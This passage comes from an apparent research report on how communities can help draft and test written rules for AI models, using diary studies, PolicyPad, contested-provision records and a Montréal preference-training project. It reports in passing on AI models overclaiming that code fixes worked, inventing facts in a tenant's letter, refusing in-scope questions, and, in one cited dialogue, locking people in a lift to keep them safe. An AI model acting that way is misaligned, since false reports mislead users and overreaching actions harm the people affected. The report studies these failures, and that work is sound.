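A session can also start from failures that participants have already experienced. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 researchers from their academic networks, in fields ranging from machine learning to the humanities, and asked them to keep a diary of their work with language models for two weeks before a design workshop. Whenever a model's reply did not fit the situation, participants recorded what they had been trying to do and why, how the reply differed from what they expected, what they did about it and how it ended.

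They then met in four groups of three, for about three hours. Each person described two diary entries, said why they mattered and named the value at stake. Arzberger and colleagues explained what they meant by a value but gave no list of values, to avoid suggesting answers. Each group chose one kind of misalignment, described what it would want instead, picked images that captured how this would feel, and sketched controls for it.

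Most of the entries concerned ordinary failures. One model invented part of a theory. Another, asked about movements against slavery, returned mostly American material. A third called its repairs to some code "bulletproof" when they didn't work. When one participant asked how to protect research subjects who became distressed, the model replied that a study which left out people in a mental health crisis would not reflect lived experience. That participant's group later asked for a model that would help researchers work carefully with vulnerable people. A few participants reported nothing wrong.

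Participants named values including research integrity, reliability, respect, care for people and sustainability, and one group discussed how to trade reliability against sustainability. Participants rarely named values in their diaries, but the values came out when they explained why a failure had bothered them. Besides wanting better answers, some groups designed sliders for choosing between values or a map of where a model's sources came from, while others wanted help deciding when not to use a model at all.

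Diaries have some clear advantages over staged scenes. The diarists had real work to do and were well placed to judge whether a reply was useful. Nobody had invented the consequences to make a point. A specification writer could also trace the request for care with vulnerable people back to one bad answer.

But the diarists described their expectations after reading the reply, so hindsight could affect the entries even if they wrote them the same day. They could also record only the failures they noticed, so they may have missed convincing fabrications. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) instead catalogued misalignments in 593 chatbot outputs. These included refusals to answer questions within the chatbot's own subject, such as one about basic computer training, and cheerful remarks like "It's never too late!" Reviewing conversations this way can catch problems that a user would not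 have bothered to write down, although the reviewers then decide what counts as a problem.

A diary of use also leaves out people who don't use the system, such as the neighbours a tenant complains about, and it cannot cover behaviour that no model yet has. How people responded to a bad reply is uneven evidence too, because participants with more technical knowledge were more willing to keep correcting the model, while one participant had no interest in learning how. Arzberger and colleagues found that many participants struggled to identify the value at stake in a bad reply and then to turn that value into a design.

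No study has compared diaries with staged scenes on the same clause. A diary is probably the better place to start for behaviour that people already encounter, because it shows which problems matter in practice. Staged scenes are necessary for proposed behaviour, and for giving a whole group the same case to judge. An organiser can combine the two by choosing a diary entry, removing the names and hiding the model's reply. The other participants, unlike the diarist, then predict the reply before they see it.

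### Keeping concerns in the discussion

Participants in the museum groups had written down their own ideas, and the organisers had asked them to listen to one another and not to dominate. Concerns still disappeared, which suggests that an organiser has to do more than collect ideas at the start.

A visible list is the simplest addition. In one encouraging example from the museum workshops, members of a group returned to an earlier worksheet and began to discuss emergency power, which then appeared in their final presentation. This is a single incident, though, and the other groups had worksheets too. Kubota and colleagues suggest pausing between pictures to ask what is missing and who would use and maintain the technology. They also propose software that would compare the discussion with the pictures and point out neglected concerns, but they tested neither idea.

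Omissions were especially noticeable when facilitators combined ideas about different places and purposes in one picture. Making separate pictures from different people's prompts, such as one of disaster signs and another of colour-changing roads, could prevent one concern from crowding out another. Dow and colleagues (2010) warn that improving a single design step by step can blind designers to alternatives, so they perfect one idea and never find a better one.

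Showing alternatives is the only one of these remedies with experimental support, and that support is indirect. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006) asked 48 students and recent graduates to try paper versions of a home heating control. Thirty-six people saw one of three designs, and 12 saw all three. Each design scored lower on a ten-point scale when people saw it with the others than when they saw it alone. The scores were 8.13 against 9.08 for round dials, 6.89 against 7.92 for sliders, and 8.39 against 8.83 for drop-down lists, though the last difference could be due to chance. People who saw a single design were also more reluctant to criticise it. Tohidi and colleagues had thought that a choice of designs would make criticism easier by showing participants that nobody was yet committed to one. But seeing all three did not lead to better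 suggestions for improvement, and nobody has repeated the experiment with rival clauses.

Rotating who speaks first is easy and should stop the same person from setting the subject every time. In a group with a clear hierarchy, the most junior member could start. But neither the museum workshops nor the Delft study tried this, and it would not have helped the participant whose park was missing from the picture.

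A return round deals with that problem. Before the final private judgement, the facilitator reads out every concern still marked "not discussed" and asks whether the group wants to accept it, reject it or leave it open. Twenty concerns at half a minute each would take ten minutes. Nobody has tested this either, and it could give too much weight to passing remarks, because agreeing with everything on a list is easy. Giving each person three private votes would make them choose. A concern with only one vote should stay on the record, particularly if it came from someone the clause would affect more than the rest of the group.

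## Turning reactions into written rules

At the end of a session, the organiser has scores, reasons and a list of concerns, but no clause. OpenAI has turned survey answers into changes to the Model Spec, and an organiser with a session record has more to work with, because it shows why people reacted as they did. Getting from there to a clause takes five steps:

1. Separate the verdict from the reason for it.
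2. State the reason as a rule.
3. Find the rule's scope and its exceptions.
4. Run a model under the rule and read the replies.
5. Test the rule on held-out cases, meaning situations that nobody used in writing it.

If step 4 or 5 fails, the drafters usually return to an earlier step. As in reflective equilibrium, they may change either the rule or their view of the case, but as a group they also have to agree on a text.

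Suppose a tenants' association is planning an assistant to help its members deal with their landlord. A panel of ten members drafts the clause "Always take the tenant's side" and tries it on a model. A tenant with a leaking kitchen ceiling asks for a letter demanding repairs, and mentions that he phoned the landlord about the leak two weeks ago. The letter is firm and well written, but it claims he has complained in writing every month since March. All ten members reject the letter.

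### Finding the reason behind a verdict

The members have different reasons. One thinks it is wrong to lie, even to a landlord. Another expects the landlord to check the records and thinks no tribunal would then believe the tenant. A third objects only because the assistant exaggerated on the tenant's behalf without being asked.

The facilitator can tell these reasons apart by changing the case. If nobody could check the claim, the member worried about the tribunal would accept the letter. If the tenant had asked for the false claim, the third member would accept it. A clause based only on the risk of discovery would let the assistant tell any lie the landlord could not disprove, which the first member would reject.

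Asking people for their reasons is much better than guessing them afterwards. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models propose principles that might explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies, then use those principles to predict further choices. The predictions were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the errors must be due to people disagreeing with one another, but the principles evidently left out much of the reasoning behind the choices.

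Clifford and colleagues also found that a list of principles does not settle what to do when two of them conflict. They applied the same principles in two ways, by having a language model weigh them and by counting how many favoured each reply. The two methods agreed on only 73% of the choices. A list made up of "help the tenant" and "be honest" would have the same problem, because the two principles conflict in the letter about the leak. The panel's clause therefore has to give one of them priority.

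Members may also agree about a case but disagree about the clause, or the reverse. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that separates these disagreements. Users vote on whether a particular behaviour should be allowed, whatever the current rule, and give a reason. They separately label the case to show whether the current rule allows it, forbids it or is ambiguous. If most people would forbid something that the rule allows, a warning suggests editing the rule. If most people are unsure about the case, no warning appears, because they need to discuss it before anyone rewrites the rule. Anyone who edits a rule must then recheck the labels on its related cases.

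In a trial, 68 students in two university classes spent three days writing rules for using generative AI in their own courses. Within each class, Kuo and colleagues randomly assigned students to the full website or to a version with the same editing and discussion pages but no special support for cases. They counted a rule as well supported if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the group's size.

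| | With cases | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Well-supported rules, first class | 14 of 19 (74%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Well-supported rules, second class | 8 of 11 (73%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |

In the second class, the two groups produced almost the same number of well-supported rules. The main difference was that the group with cases wrote fewer rules that failed to win support. The full website also had AI assistants that suggested cases and wording, so the results may not be due to the cases alone. Students from outside the classes saw no significant difference in quality between the two sets of rules, and some found the rules written with cases too detailed to keep track of. The trial is therefore better evidence that cases help a group agree than that they help it write better rules.

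### Wording, scope and exceptions

The panel settles on "lying is wrong" as its reason and rewrites the clause as "Take the tenant's side, but be honest and state only what the tenant can prove." The members think they know what this means, but different models may interpret it differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution and asked five language models whether the replies in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models also tended to read rules broadly, according to their apparent purpose rather than their literal words.

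Small changes in wording can remove much of this disagreement. He and colleagues had a language model revise five of the rules, then tested the revisions on 5,000 other conversations. They measured disagreement among 12 ways of interpreting each rule, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (an even split). One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Rewording it to say that replies must not "promote or condone" them lowered the score from 0.265 to 0.027.

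But these are different rules. A recipe for lemon cake arguably breaks the original rule, because it does nothing to oppose slavery, but it plainly satisfies the revision. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, although He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not be the one its makers intended. Courts can often consult a record of why legislators passed a law, but He and colleagues point out that AI developers keep no such record for their rules. The panel could create one by attaching its members' reasons to the clause.

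The panel also has to decide where the clause applies. When the assistant writes to a landlord for a tenant, taking the tenant's side means making the best honest case for the tenant. When it advises the tenant privately, the same clause might lead it to assure him that he will win a dispute he is likely to lose. The clause should therefore cover what the assistant writes on a tenant's behalf, and a separate clause should cover advice.

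Each participant is asked on the session's record sheet for a case that would change the answer, so the sheets are a good place to look for exceptions. An exception should include its reason, because one like "except in letters about leaks" would repair only one reply. Clifford and colleagues improved weak principles by showing a language model where each had succeeded and failed, so that it could fix the failures without losing the successes. The clearer wording raised agreement between their two ways of applying the principles from 73% to 78%, but accuracy in predicting people's choices rose by only about one percentage point when a language model did the weighing.

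### What drafters miss without a model

Some consequences of a rule are hard to foresee from its text. In a dialogue described by He and colleagues, GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. A couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic asked to go to the lobby. The model shut the doors and locked the couple in the lift to keep them safe.

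In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed nine clinical mental-health experts who had to draft rules without seeing such results. Between January and April 2024, OpenAI and outside researchers held 19 online workshops with the experts to write rules for how a model should answer questions about mental health. Each lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and not everyone attended every time. The experts sorted sample questions into categories, then drafted rules and voted on them.

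The group wrote a rule barring the model from minimising a user's feelings, after one expert explained that clinicians sometimes do this to good effect but that a model could not easily identify when it would help. The experts never saw whether the rule worked, because they had no model that followed it. They could have opened an ordinary chatbot at any time, but Feng and colleagues did not see anyone test a rule on one. One expert said that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". An earlier paper on the workshops, *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024), argues that public consultations on AI have the same weakness, because people contribute early and may not see the effect of their contributions until the company has trained and released the model.

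Sample questions from users were more productive than abstract discussion. After reading them, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe a person's dark thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested asking people to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, and a third wanted the model to ask what a person could afford before recommending a therapist.

The experts also spent a lot of time on wording, and several later thought this was a poor use of their expertise. The researchers suggest leaving the polishing to a language model. That would save time, but even a small change, such as from "oppose" to "not condone", can alter what a rule requires, so the people who drafted the rule should see the polished version and the replies a model produces when following it.

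### PolicyPad against a simpler tool

PolicyPad grew out of these workshops, and the experts commented on early versions during the last three. Each member has a private panel of scenarios beside the shared editor. The scenarios are sample conversations between a user and a chatbot. A member can continue a conversation under the draft rules, ask for a new reply or flag a bad one.

The group can also open a scenario in the shared document and edit the model's reply together. PolicyPad then suggests a rule that should make the model answer more like the edited version. Whenever the group saves its draft, PolicyPad produces new replies to all the scenarios and checks the draft against a short list of standards, which Feng and colleagues call heuristics. For example, if a rule applies only in some situations, it should specify them.

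Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, in eight groups of two to four. In a 90-minute session, each group spent 25 minutes drafting rules with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler tool. They wrote about conversational tone with one tool and safety limits with the other, and the researchers varied the order and which tool went with which topic. The simpler tool had the same shared editor and live model but lacked the built-in scenarios, heuristics and suggested rules. Groups could, however, ask for a separate document with the scenarios' opening messages.

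The researchers then counted how many rules were novel, meaning they added something to OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's constitution and a set of principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. A language model first selected the rules that met three definitions of novelty, and two members of the research team then judged those rules. After the session, the experts rated rules written by another group in their own field.

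| | PolicyPad | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Novel rules | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all rules written | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| Covers important considerations (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement with the rules (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |

The difference in novelty is large. Judging from the percentages, the groups wrote about 77 rules with PolicyPad and 55 with the simpler tool, and a larger share of the PolicyPad rules were novel. But Feng and colleagues report no significance test for novelty, and rules written by the same group are not independent. The two judges also agreed only moderately at first, with a score of 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled most of their differences by discussion.

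Both tools let people see a model's replies, so the comparison does not show that seeing replies helps people write rules. The difference must come from something else, most likely the shared scenarios, the heuristics and the help with drafting, but the study does not show which of these mattered. Groups also had 15 minutes to learn PolicyPad and five minutes to learn the simpler tool, and five of the mental-health experts had taken part in the workshops that led to PolicyPad.

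A novel rule may also be a bad one. Many of the new rules were specific and sensible, such as giving crisis information briefly to someone in severe distress, or answering "what can I do" questions about the law but referring "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. But one legal group wanted the model to withhold help if it could not find out essential details, such as the date of an offence, which might leave a frightened person who does not know them without any help. PolicyPad's rules were rated no higher, so the ratings provide no evidence that the additional novelty made the rules better.

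The groups accepted every rule that PolicyPad suggested. One expert explained that even imperfect suggestions gave the group other ideas. That is a reasonable way to brainstorm, but some rules in the final drafts may reflect the model's idea of what the experts meant. A facilitator could ask someone to argue against each suggestion before the group votes on it, or have the members write their own version first.

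Members also rarely challenged each other directly, perhaps out of politeness, yet the groups reached different conclusions. Some mental-health experts thought a model acting as a therapist could be a temporary solution for people on long waiting lists, while others wanted it to keep its replies generic until it had assessed the user. Legal groups disagreed about whether a model should recommend any action. An organiser who had run only one group could easily have mistaken its agreement for agreement across the profession. Running several groups on the same clause and comparing their drafts is a simple precaution.

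These participants were experts, nearly all of them in the United States, and the study provides little evidence about how a community would use the tool. Feng, Cheong and colleagues suggest that the experts could be anyone with close experience of the subject, such as teachers when a school system is adapting a model, which in mental health would include patients. Several groups wanted the model to assess a user's risk thoroughly before engaging deeply, and a patient who had answered the same intake questions at several clinics might have objected.

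### Testing the tenants' clause on 20 new cases

Before the tenants' panel revised its clause, the facilitator asked other members of the association to write down 20 situations from their own experience, and did not show them to the panel. The same model now answers each situation twice, once under "Always take the tenant's side" and once under the revision. Fifteen members who drafted neither clause read the replies in random order, without knowing which clause produced each one, and decide by majority whether each is acceptable.

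| | Acceptable under the revision | Unacceptable under the revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable under the original** | 10 | 2 |
| **Unacceptable under the original** | 7 | 1 |

The number of acceptable replies has risen from 12 to 17. Seven cases have improved and two have got worse, which the totals alone would not show. This is encouraging but not conclusive. If the revision had made no real difference, each of the nine changed cases would have been as likely to get worse as to improve, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to two, in either direction, would be:

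2 × (1 + 9 + 36) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.18

An eight-to-one split would have had a probability of only about 0.04. A model's replies vary, so the facilitator should also generate several for each case before treating a change as real.

Before adopting the revised clause, the panel should read the two cases where it gave worse results. In one, a tenant's boiler has failed and she remembers calling the landlord on Monday, but has no record of the call. Under the revision, the assistant left the call out of her letter because she could not prove it. Nearly all the judges objected to this, and the panel agrees with them, so the fault is in the wording. The panel wanted to stop the assistant from inventing facts, but "can prove" also excluded things the tenant remembers and has no record of. The panel changes the clause to: "Take the tenant's side in letters. Do not state anything the tenant has not told you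 or that you have reason to think is untrue. Present what the tenant remembers as the tenant's own account."

In the other case, a tenant wants to answer a noise complaint and mentions to the assistant that her brother has been renting her spare room without the landlord's permission. Under the original clause, the letter dealt with the noise and left him out. Under the revision, the assistant read "be honest" broadly and told the landlord about him. Nine judges found the disclosure unacceptable and six accepted it. New wording could produce either reply but would not make the judges agree, so the panel first needs to find out why they disagree.

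One reply was unacceptable under both clauses. Two members of the association had quarrelled over a shared garden, and one asked for help with a complaint about the other. The phrase "the tenant's side" gives no guidance when both people are tenants. Botender's search for overly narrow wording might have found this gap earlier. The panel should decide whether to write a separate clause for disputes between members or refer those disputes to a human adviser.

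Once the panel has used these cases to change the wording, they are no longer held out. The panel should still rerun them after every edit, as Botender does, along with the ten cases that were acceptable throughout. But the next test needs situations the panel has not seen. Otherwise the panel could keep adding exceptions until all 20 replies were acceptable and still have a clause that fails in new situations.

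### Recording disagreement

If the panel decides the brother's case by majority vote and records only the result, later readers of the clause will think the association agreed. To avoid this, *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), which discusses national AI models using Denmark as its example, proposes giving each provision of a model's constitution one of three statuses. A provision is settled if deliberation has produced a text to which nobody has a material objection. It is contested if good-faith disagreement remains, in which case the document contains a primary text and one or more minority texts. It is underdetermined if the drafters have deliberately left the matter open until someone applies the provision, for example because the law differs from place to place.

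The tenants' association could record its work like this:

| Subject | Status | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts in letters | Settled | "Do not state anything the tenant has not told you or that you have reason to think is untrue." |
| True facts that would harm the tenant | Contested | Primary: "Leave them out unless the law requires them." Minority: "Do not help a tenant conceal an unauthorised sublet." |
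| Withholding rent until the landlord makes repairs | Underdetermined | "Follow the law where the tenant lives." |

A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement over it meets three criteria. The disagreement must persist after people have discussed it with the relevant information, it must be held by a section of the community rather than by scattered individuals, and it must be about values rather than facts. Whoever proposes marking a provision as contested must show that all three criteria are met, so that a committee cannot use the label to avoid hard decisions.

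In the brother's case, the panel would first ask a housing adviser whether the tenant has a legal duty to mention him. If she does, the primary text already requires the letter to mention him, which may settle much of the argument. Suppose instead that she has no such duty and the judges still disagree. Suppose also that five of the six who accepted the disclosure are waiting for a larger flat and believe that secret sublets keep homes from families like theirs, while only one of the other nine is on the waiting list. The disagreement then seems to meet the criteria.

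Fifteen people are too few to show that the whole association is divided in this way. The criterion about sections of the community could also exclude an important objection from the only person in the room who is hiding from a violent partner. That objection should stay on the record even if it does not yet qualify for a minority text.

Beltoft and colleagues want the same committee to draft both the primary and minority texts, because a minority position written badly by someone else is easy to dismiss. Each text should also record who advanced it and why. The committee reviews contested provisions regularly. It can mark one as settled if the disagreement has ended, or make a minority text the primary one. The record will show whether the same section of the community is in the minority at every review.

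Beltoft and colleagues mention three ways an assistant could handle a provision with this status, and the right one depends on the provision. The assistant could tell the tenant that members disagree and explain both views. It could follow the primary text unless a local branch has chosen the minority text. It could also hand the case to a human adviser, which may be best if someone could lose their home because of a mistake.

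Beltoft and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether hostile participants could take over such a process. In each run, 1,000 simulated citizens proposed and challenged provisions, and a committee of 50 voted on them. The process counted as robust if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95% of the runs. It met that standard with up to 55% of citizens trying to insert harmful provisions, or up to 80% trying to clog the committee with false claims of disagreement. With an even mix of the two, the limit was 65%.

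These figures depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The model's developers held half the committee's seats and were all assumed to be honest. When developers held only a quarter of the seats and at least three-quarters of the citizens were hostile, typically every adopted provision was harmful. The hostile citizens also acted independently, whereas in a real campaign they would probably coordinate. Every provision was either harmful or harmless, and honest members could tell which with 85% accuracy.

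The simulation also did not divide the community into groups, so it could not test whether the process protects a minority like the tenants on the waiting list. Its most practical result is that the committee could not keep up with its workload. The committee could handle 20 items per round, and new proposals alone took up all of that. Even with no hostile citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds.

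## Turning a community's criteria into training data: the Montréal public-space project

Most preference training needs one winner for every pair of examples, so it cannot record disagreement as a written clause can. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in Montréal that turned a community's values into such pairwise comparisons. Over two years, residents explained what makes a public space inclusive, described such spaces and judged thousands of generated pictures of them. Researchers then used the judgements to retrain the image generator. Developers train language models in much the same way, using pairs of replies instead of pairs of pictures.

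### From 634 concepts to six criteria

The researchers contacted 100 community organisations and worked with 30 of them, including groups for disabled people, immigrants and LGBTQ+ residents. In six workshops with 28 people in total, they projected 16 images of existing public spaces, two at a time, and asked for reactions. The participants came up with 634 concepts, from lighting and seating to signs in several languages, which the researchers merged into 35 criteria. Participants in a further workshop and 34 interviews then ranked and refined the list until six remained: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. They considered importance and local relevance as well as how often a concept came up, which gave rare but serious needs a better chance of being kept.

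Some merging was unavoidable because nobody can judge a picture against 634 criteria, but the final six are only one possible summary. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a sister project in Montréal, Street Review, in which 28 interviewees produced more than 600 descriptions of streets. The researchers grouped these under accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Safety became part of inclusivity, and aesthetics is not among the other project's six criteria. Two careful projects in the same city therefore produced different criteria, and models trained on the two sets would have learned from different judgements.

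### Imagining the spaces

Next, 24 people wrote 440 prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. *WeDesign*, which appears to describe the same session, lists them as 14 residents and ten professionals (five AI specialists and five architects or planners). Residents contributed most of the ideas.

The pictures appeared while people were still talking, which kept them involved. One participant said "it feels like we're all brainstorming together", unlike at a lecture. Unrequested details could also be useful. After a wooden bench appeared in a picture, participants began asking for wooden benches. Like the happy accidents in the Media Lab study, this produced a design idea but not necessarily evidence of a value. The session's question sheet also asked whether each space matched what participants had imagined. Their answers could have documented the expectation gap, but the training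 data came only from later comparisons between pictures.

The model was bad at the details that mattered most to some residents. A request for "wheelchair-friendly benches" produced wheelchairs scattered around the scene, and the model seldom corrected a slope or left enough room beside a bench. Prompts that named Montréal neighbourhoods often produced pictures of a vaguely European city. French speakers found that French prompts gave more generic pictures, so they discussed their ideas in French and typed them in English. Participants also could not correct one detail without regenerating the whole scene.

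The researchers also interviewed six planning and design professionals, who thought early pictures would help residents express preferences they could not draw. One warned that "an infinity of images can create expectations too high". Architects and planners at the workshop similarly worried that an attractive scene might be impossible to build. The residents enjoyed the session more than an ordinary consultation, but the researchers ran no parallel session without pictures, so we don't know whether the pictures improved what residents asked for.

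The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, write about 2,910 more prompts, partly by imitating the residents'. GPT-4o thus wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts used for the dataset, which probably weakened the data. When participants later compared pictures, they saw a difference less often if GPT-4o had written the prompt, perhaps because its prompts were less specific to a place.

### Judging pairs of pictures

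The image model produced 16,693 pictures, and the researchers kept 13,462 for comparison. To avoid near-duplicates, they had selected the four most dissimilar pictures for each prompt. Eighteen participants compared the pictures in pairs on a website. For each pair, the site chose three of the six criteria at random, because people in a trial had found judging all six tiring. For each criterion, participants moved a slider towards the picture they thought was better, or left it in the centre.

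Participants were asked for personal judgements based on experience, at about 15 to 30 seconds a pair. They were warned that a slider left in the centre "provide[s] no distinct preference data", which may have pushed them to choose when they saw no difference. They were also told to judge the space and ignore any people in it, although the project's definition of diversity included the representation of different groups. Comments explaining a choice were optional and did not count towards each participant's target of 750 comparisons per two-week batch, so most of the reasons that a specification writer would want were probably never written down.

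The participants made 42,235 comparisons. After removing quality checks and incomplete answers, and setting some comparisons aside, the researchers had 35,510 for training.

### How preference training works

The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization, a common method for both image and language models. It works like this:

1. Take two pictures made from the same prompt and label one "chosen" and the other "rejected".
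2. Work out how much more likely the model in training is to produce each picture than the original model was.
3. Adjust the model slightly so that this increase is larger for the chosen picture than for the rejected one.
4. Repeat with thousands of other pairs, so that the model learns to favour the kind of picture people chose.

In symbols, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

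loss = −log σ(β × (*c* − *r*))

Here *c* is the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the original likelihood of the chosen picture, and *r* is the same for the rejected picture. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. Only the difference between *c* and *r* matters. (Image generators cannot easily calculate the likelihood of a picture, so in practice the training measures how well the model removes noise added to it.)

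The method cannot represent a reason, a tie or a second criterion, so the researchers had to reduce three slider positions to one label, which they did by majority. Suppose a participant finds the left-hand picture far better for accessibility, but the right-hand one slightly better for both comfort and invitingness. The right-hand picture wins by two to one, and the model learns to favour it without receiving any information about the objection over access or how strong it was.

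### What the tuned model gained

After the training, 25 people at a workshop compared pictures from the tuned model with pictures from the original.

| Result | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the tuned model | 700 | 33.3% |
| Preferred the original | 300 | 14.3% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% |

When people had a preference, they chose the tuned model 70% of the time. Mushkani puts the margin of error at about three percentage points, but the true uncertainty is larger because that calculation treats the comparisons as independent, and 25 people made all 2,100 of them.

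The gains were clearest for comfort and invitingness, and Mushkani and colleagues also mention accessibility. Inclusivity and diversity received more neutral answers. The tuned model tended to draw clearer walkways and better seating, but it did not reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. In one example about safety, a cycle path gained wider lanes but still lacked some amenities. The researchers also trained separate versions on single criteria. When they asked the accessibility version for a shopping mall with ramps, it added more stairs. One picture proves little, but it illustrates a limit of preference labels, which record which picture people chose but not which of its features led them to choose it.

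Mushkani and colleagues note that the criteria with the most training data improved most, and suggest that more data would help. But the website showed every criterion equally often, and inclusivity got the fewest definite answers because participants found it hard to see in a picture. Comfort may have improved more simply because a picture can show a bench but often not a sense of belonging, in which case more comparisons would not solve the problem.

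The test also compared the tuned model only with the untuned one, so people might have liked the new pictures because they were generally tidier. A third model, trained on picture preferences from the general public and with no connection to Montréal, would have been a useful comparison.

No single characteristic explained why participants' judgements varied. Those with mobility difficulties typically gave the original model's pictures lower scores for accessibility or safety. Some of them were also more likely to prefer the tuned model, though one disabled participant preferred it by a smaller margin. Most participants leaned towards the tuned model, but two who had joined after the workshops that set the criteria showed no clear preference. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, but if the others had learned what to look for during those workshops, residents who had not attended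 might notice less improvement.

### What the neutral answers meant

More than half of the final answers were neutral, and the training had made no use of neutral answers at all. In a doctoral thesis, Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, argues that this discarded useful evidence, because a neutral answer can have at least four meanings:

- The criterion does not show up in a picture. A photograph of a square cannot show whether the police harass people there.
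- The prompt was too vague, so the two pictures hardly differ.
- Each picture makes a different but acceptable compromise.
- One picture is better on some criteria and worse on others.

The first calls for different evidence and the second for a better prompt. The third suggests that the model can be left some freedom, and the fourth reveals a conflict that somebody has to resolve. A single slider position cannot distinguish them. The interface could easily have included separate buttons, such as "both fine" and "can't tell from this".

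Mushkani also checked whether the neutral answers came mainly from pairs of poor or similar pictures. They were more common for such pairs, but for inclusivity and diversity they remained common even when the pictures were clear and quite different. In the thesis, Mushkani takes this as a sign that people's values are unsettled or in conflict. That is plausible, but two clear, dissimilar pictures can both leave out what a person needs to judge inclusivity. Mushkani acknowledges that fatigue could also have contributed.

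### When an average satisfies nobody

Averaging ratings of real streets can hide disagreement between groups. For *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) asked 12 Montréal residents to rate 20 streets from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave one street a 4 for accessibility, while wheelchair users gave it a 1. The average, 2.5, describes neither group's experience. These groups had only two people each, so this example doesn't show how common the problem is. Discussion cleared up some disagreements, such as whether a street had a ramp, but others persisted.

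Building to the average of what people want can produce a design that suits neither group. In an invented example, ten wheelchair users want a street with no kerb, and ten residents with very little sight want a kerb at least 60 millimetres high so they can find the edge of the road with a cane. The average is 30 millimetres, which is high enough to obstruct a wheelchair and low enough for a cane to miss.

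Preference training handles the same conflict differently but no better, because the model doesn't learn that there is a conflict. If all 20 people compare a picture of a flat street with one of a street with a high kerb, the vote is ten to ten. The loss is then lowest when *c* equals *r*, so the model continues to draw whatever kerbs it drew before. If two of the residents with little sight stay at home, the vote is ten to eight and the model starts to favour flat streets.

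The reasons suggest a solution. The wheelchair users need a level route and the other residents need to feel where the road begins, so a flat crossing with a textured strip might suit both. Nobody would find that solution by counting votes on the first two pictures, and it might not appear in any picture if the generator rarely draws textured paving.

Under Mushkani's 2026 proposals, a city could combine scores only where agreement is high and residents have negotiated a common benchmark. The city would report contested criteria separately and keep a public record of the disagreement, much as the Danish proposal does for contested provisions. The city could not present generated pictures as evidence of public support. These limits are sensible, but no city has yet tested the whole scheme, and Mushkani warns that officials could complete the paperwork without changing any decision.

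### What carries over to language models

A developer couldn't use any of the Montréal judgements to train a tenants' assistant, because a preference for a shady bench doesn't show how to answer a question about rent arrears. But the form of the data carries over almost exactly. The developer can show tenants two replies instead of two pictures, ask which is more honest, respectful or useful, and train on the replies they choose. Combining the three answers by majority and dropping the ties would lose the same information.

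Text makes some of these losses easier to avoid. As with written cases, a developer can change one sentence of a reply and ask again, which the Montréal residents could not do with a single bench. An assistant can also adapt to each person, for example by asking a tenant whether she wants a blunt or a gentle answer, whereas everyone on a street shares the same kerb. Some conflicts remain because no setting can satisfy both sides, as when the letter to the landlord about the noise complaint either mentions the tenant's brother or leaves him out.

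Text also fails to show some things, notably gradual effects. A tenant comparing two friendly replies cannot see whether one would, over months, discourage people from calling a housing officer. Similarly, a sense of belonging does not show in a photograph.

The Montréal work includes one small experiment with a language model, which involved no training. In *Prompt Commons*, Mushkani (2025) placed prompts from a community collection in the model's input and asked it to choose between a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a compromise answer to disputed questions about transport and public space. The model chose the compromise 24% of the time with a prompt by a single author, and between 48% and 52% of the time with community prompts. Reviewers from six groups, including older and disabled people, gave an average satisfaction score of 4.9 out of 7 for a curated set of community prompts, compared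 with 4.35 for the single author's prompt.

However, the single author's prompt was deliberately opinionated, and a blander one might also have produced more compromises. The pilot covered only one model and a small set of questions. The community does not necessarily want a compromise, as the 30-millimetre kerb shows.

A developer who trains on a community's judgements should keep the original answers as well as the final labels. For each pair of replies, the record would include the score on each criterion, what any tie meant, a short reason and, with consent, the person's group. Training could start with the pairs on which the groups agree. The developer could then return the remaining pairs to the people drafting the clause, and test the trained model separately with each group on held-out requests.

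## How surveys and deliberative polls compare

A company that wants the public's views on a clause could send out a questionnaire instead of using a speculative artefact. It could also hold a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample answers a survey, reads a balanced briefing, discusses the subject in moderated groups and answers the survey again. AI companies have tried both. Comparing them with speculative artefacts is difficult because the methods differ in several ways at once.

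### Four ingredients

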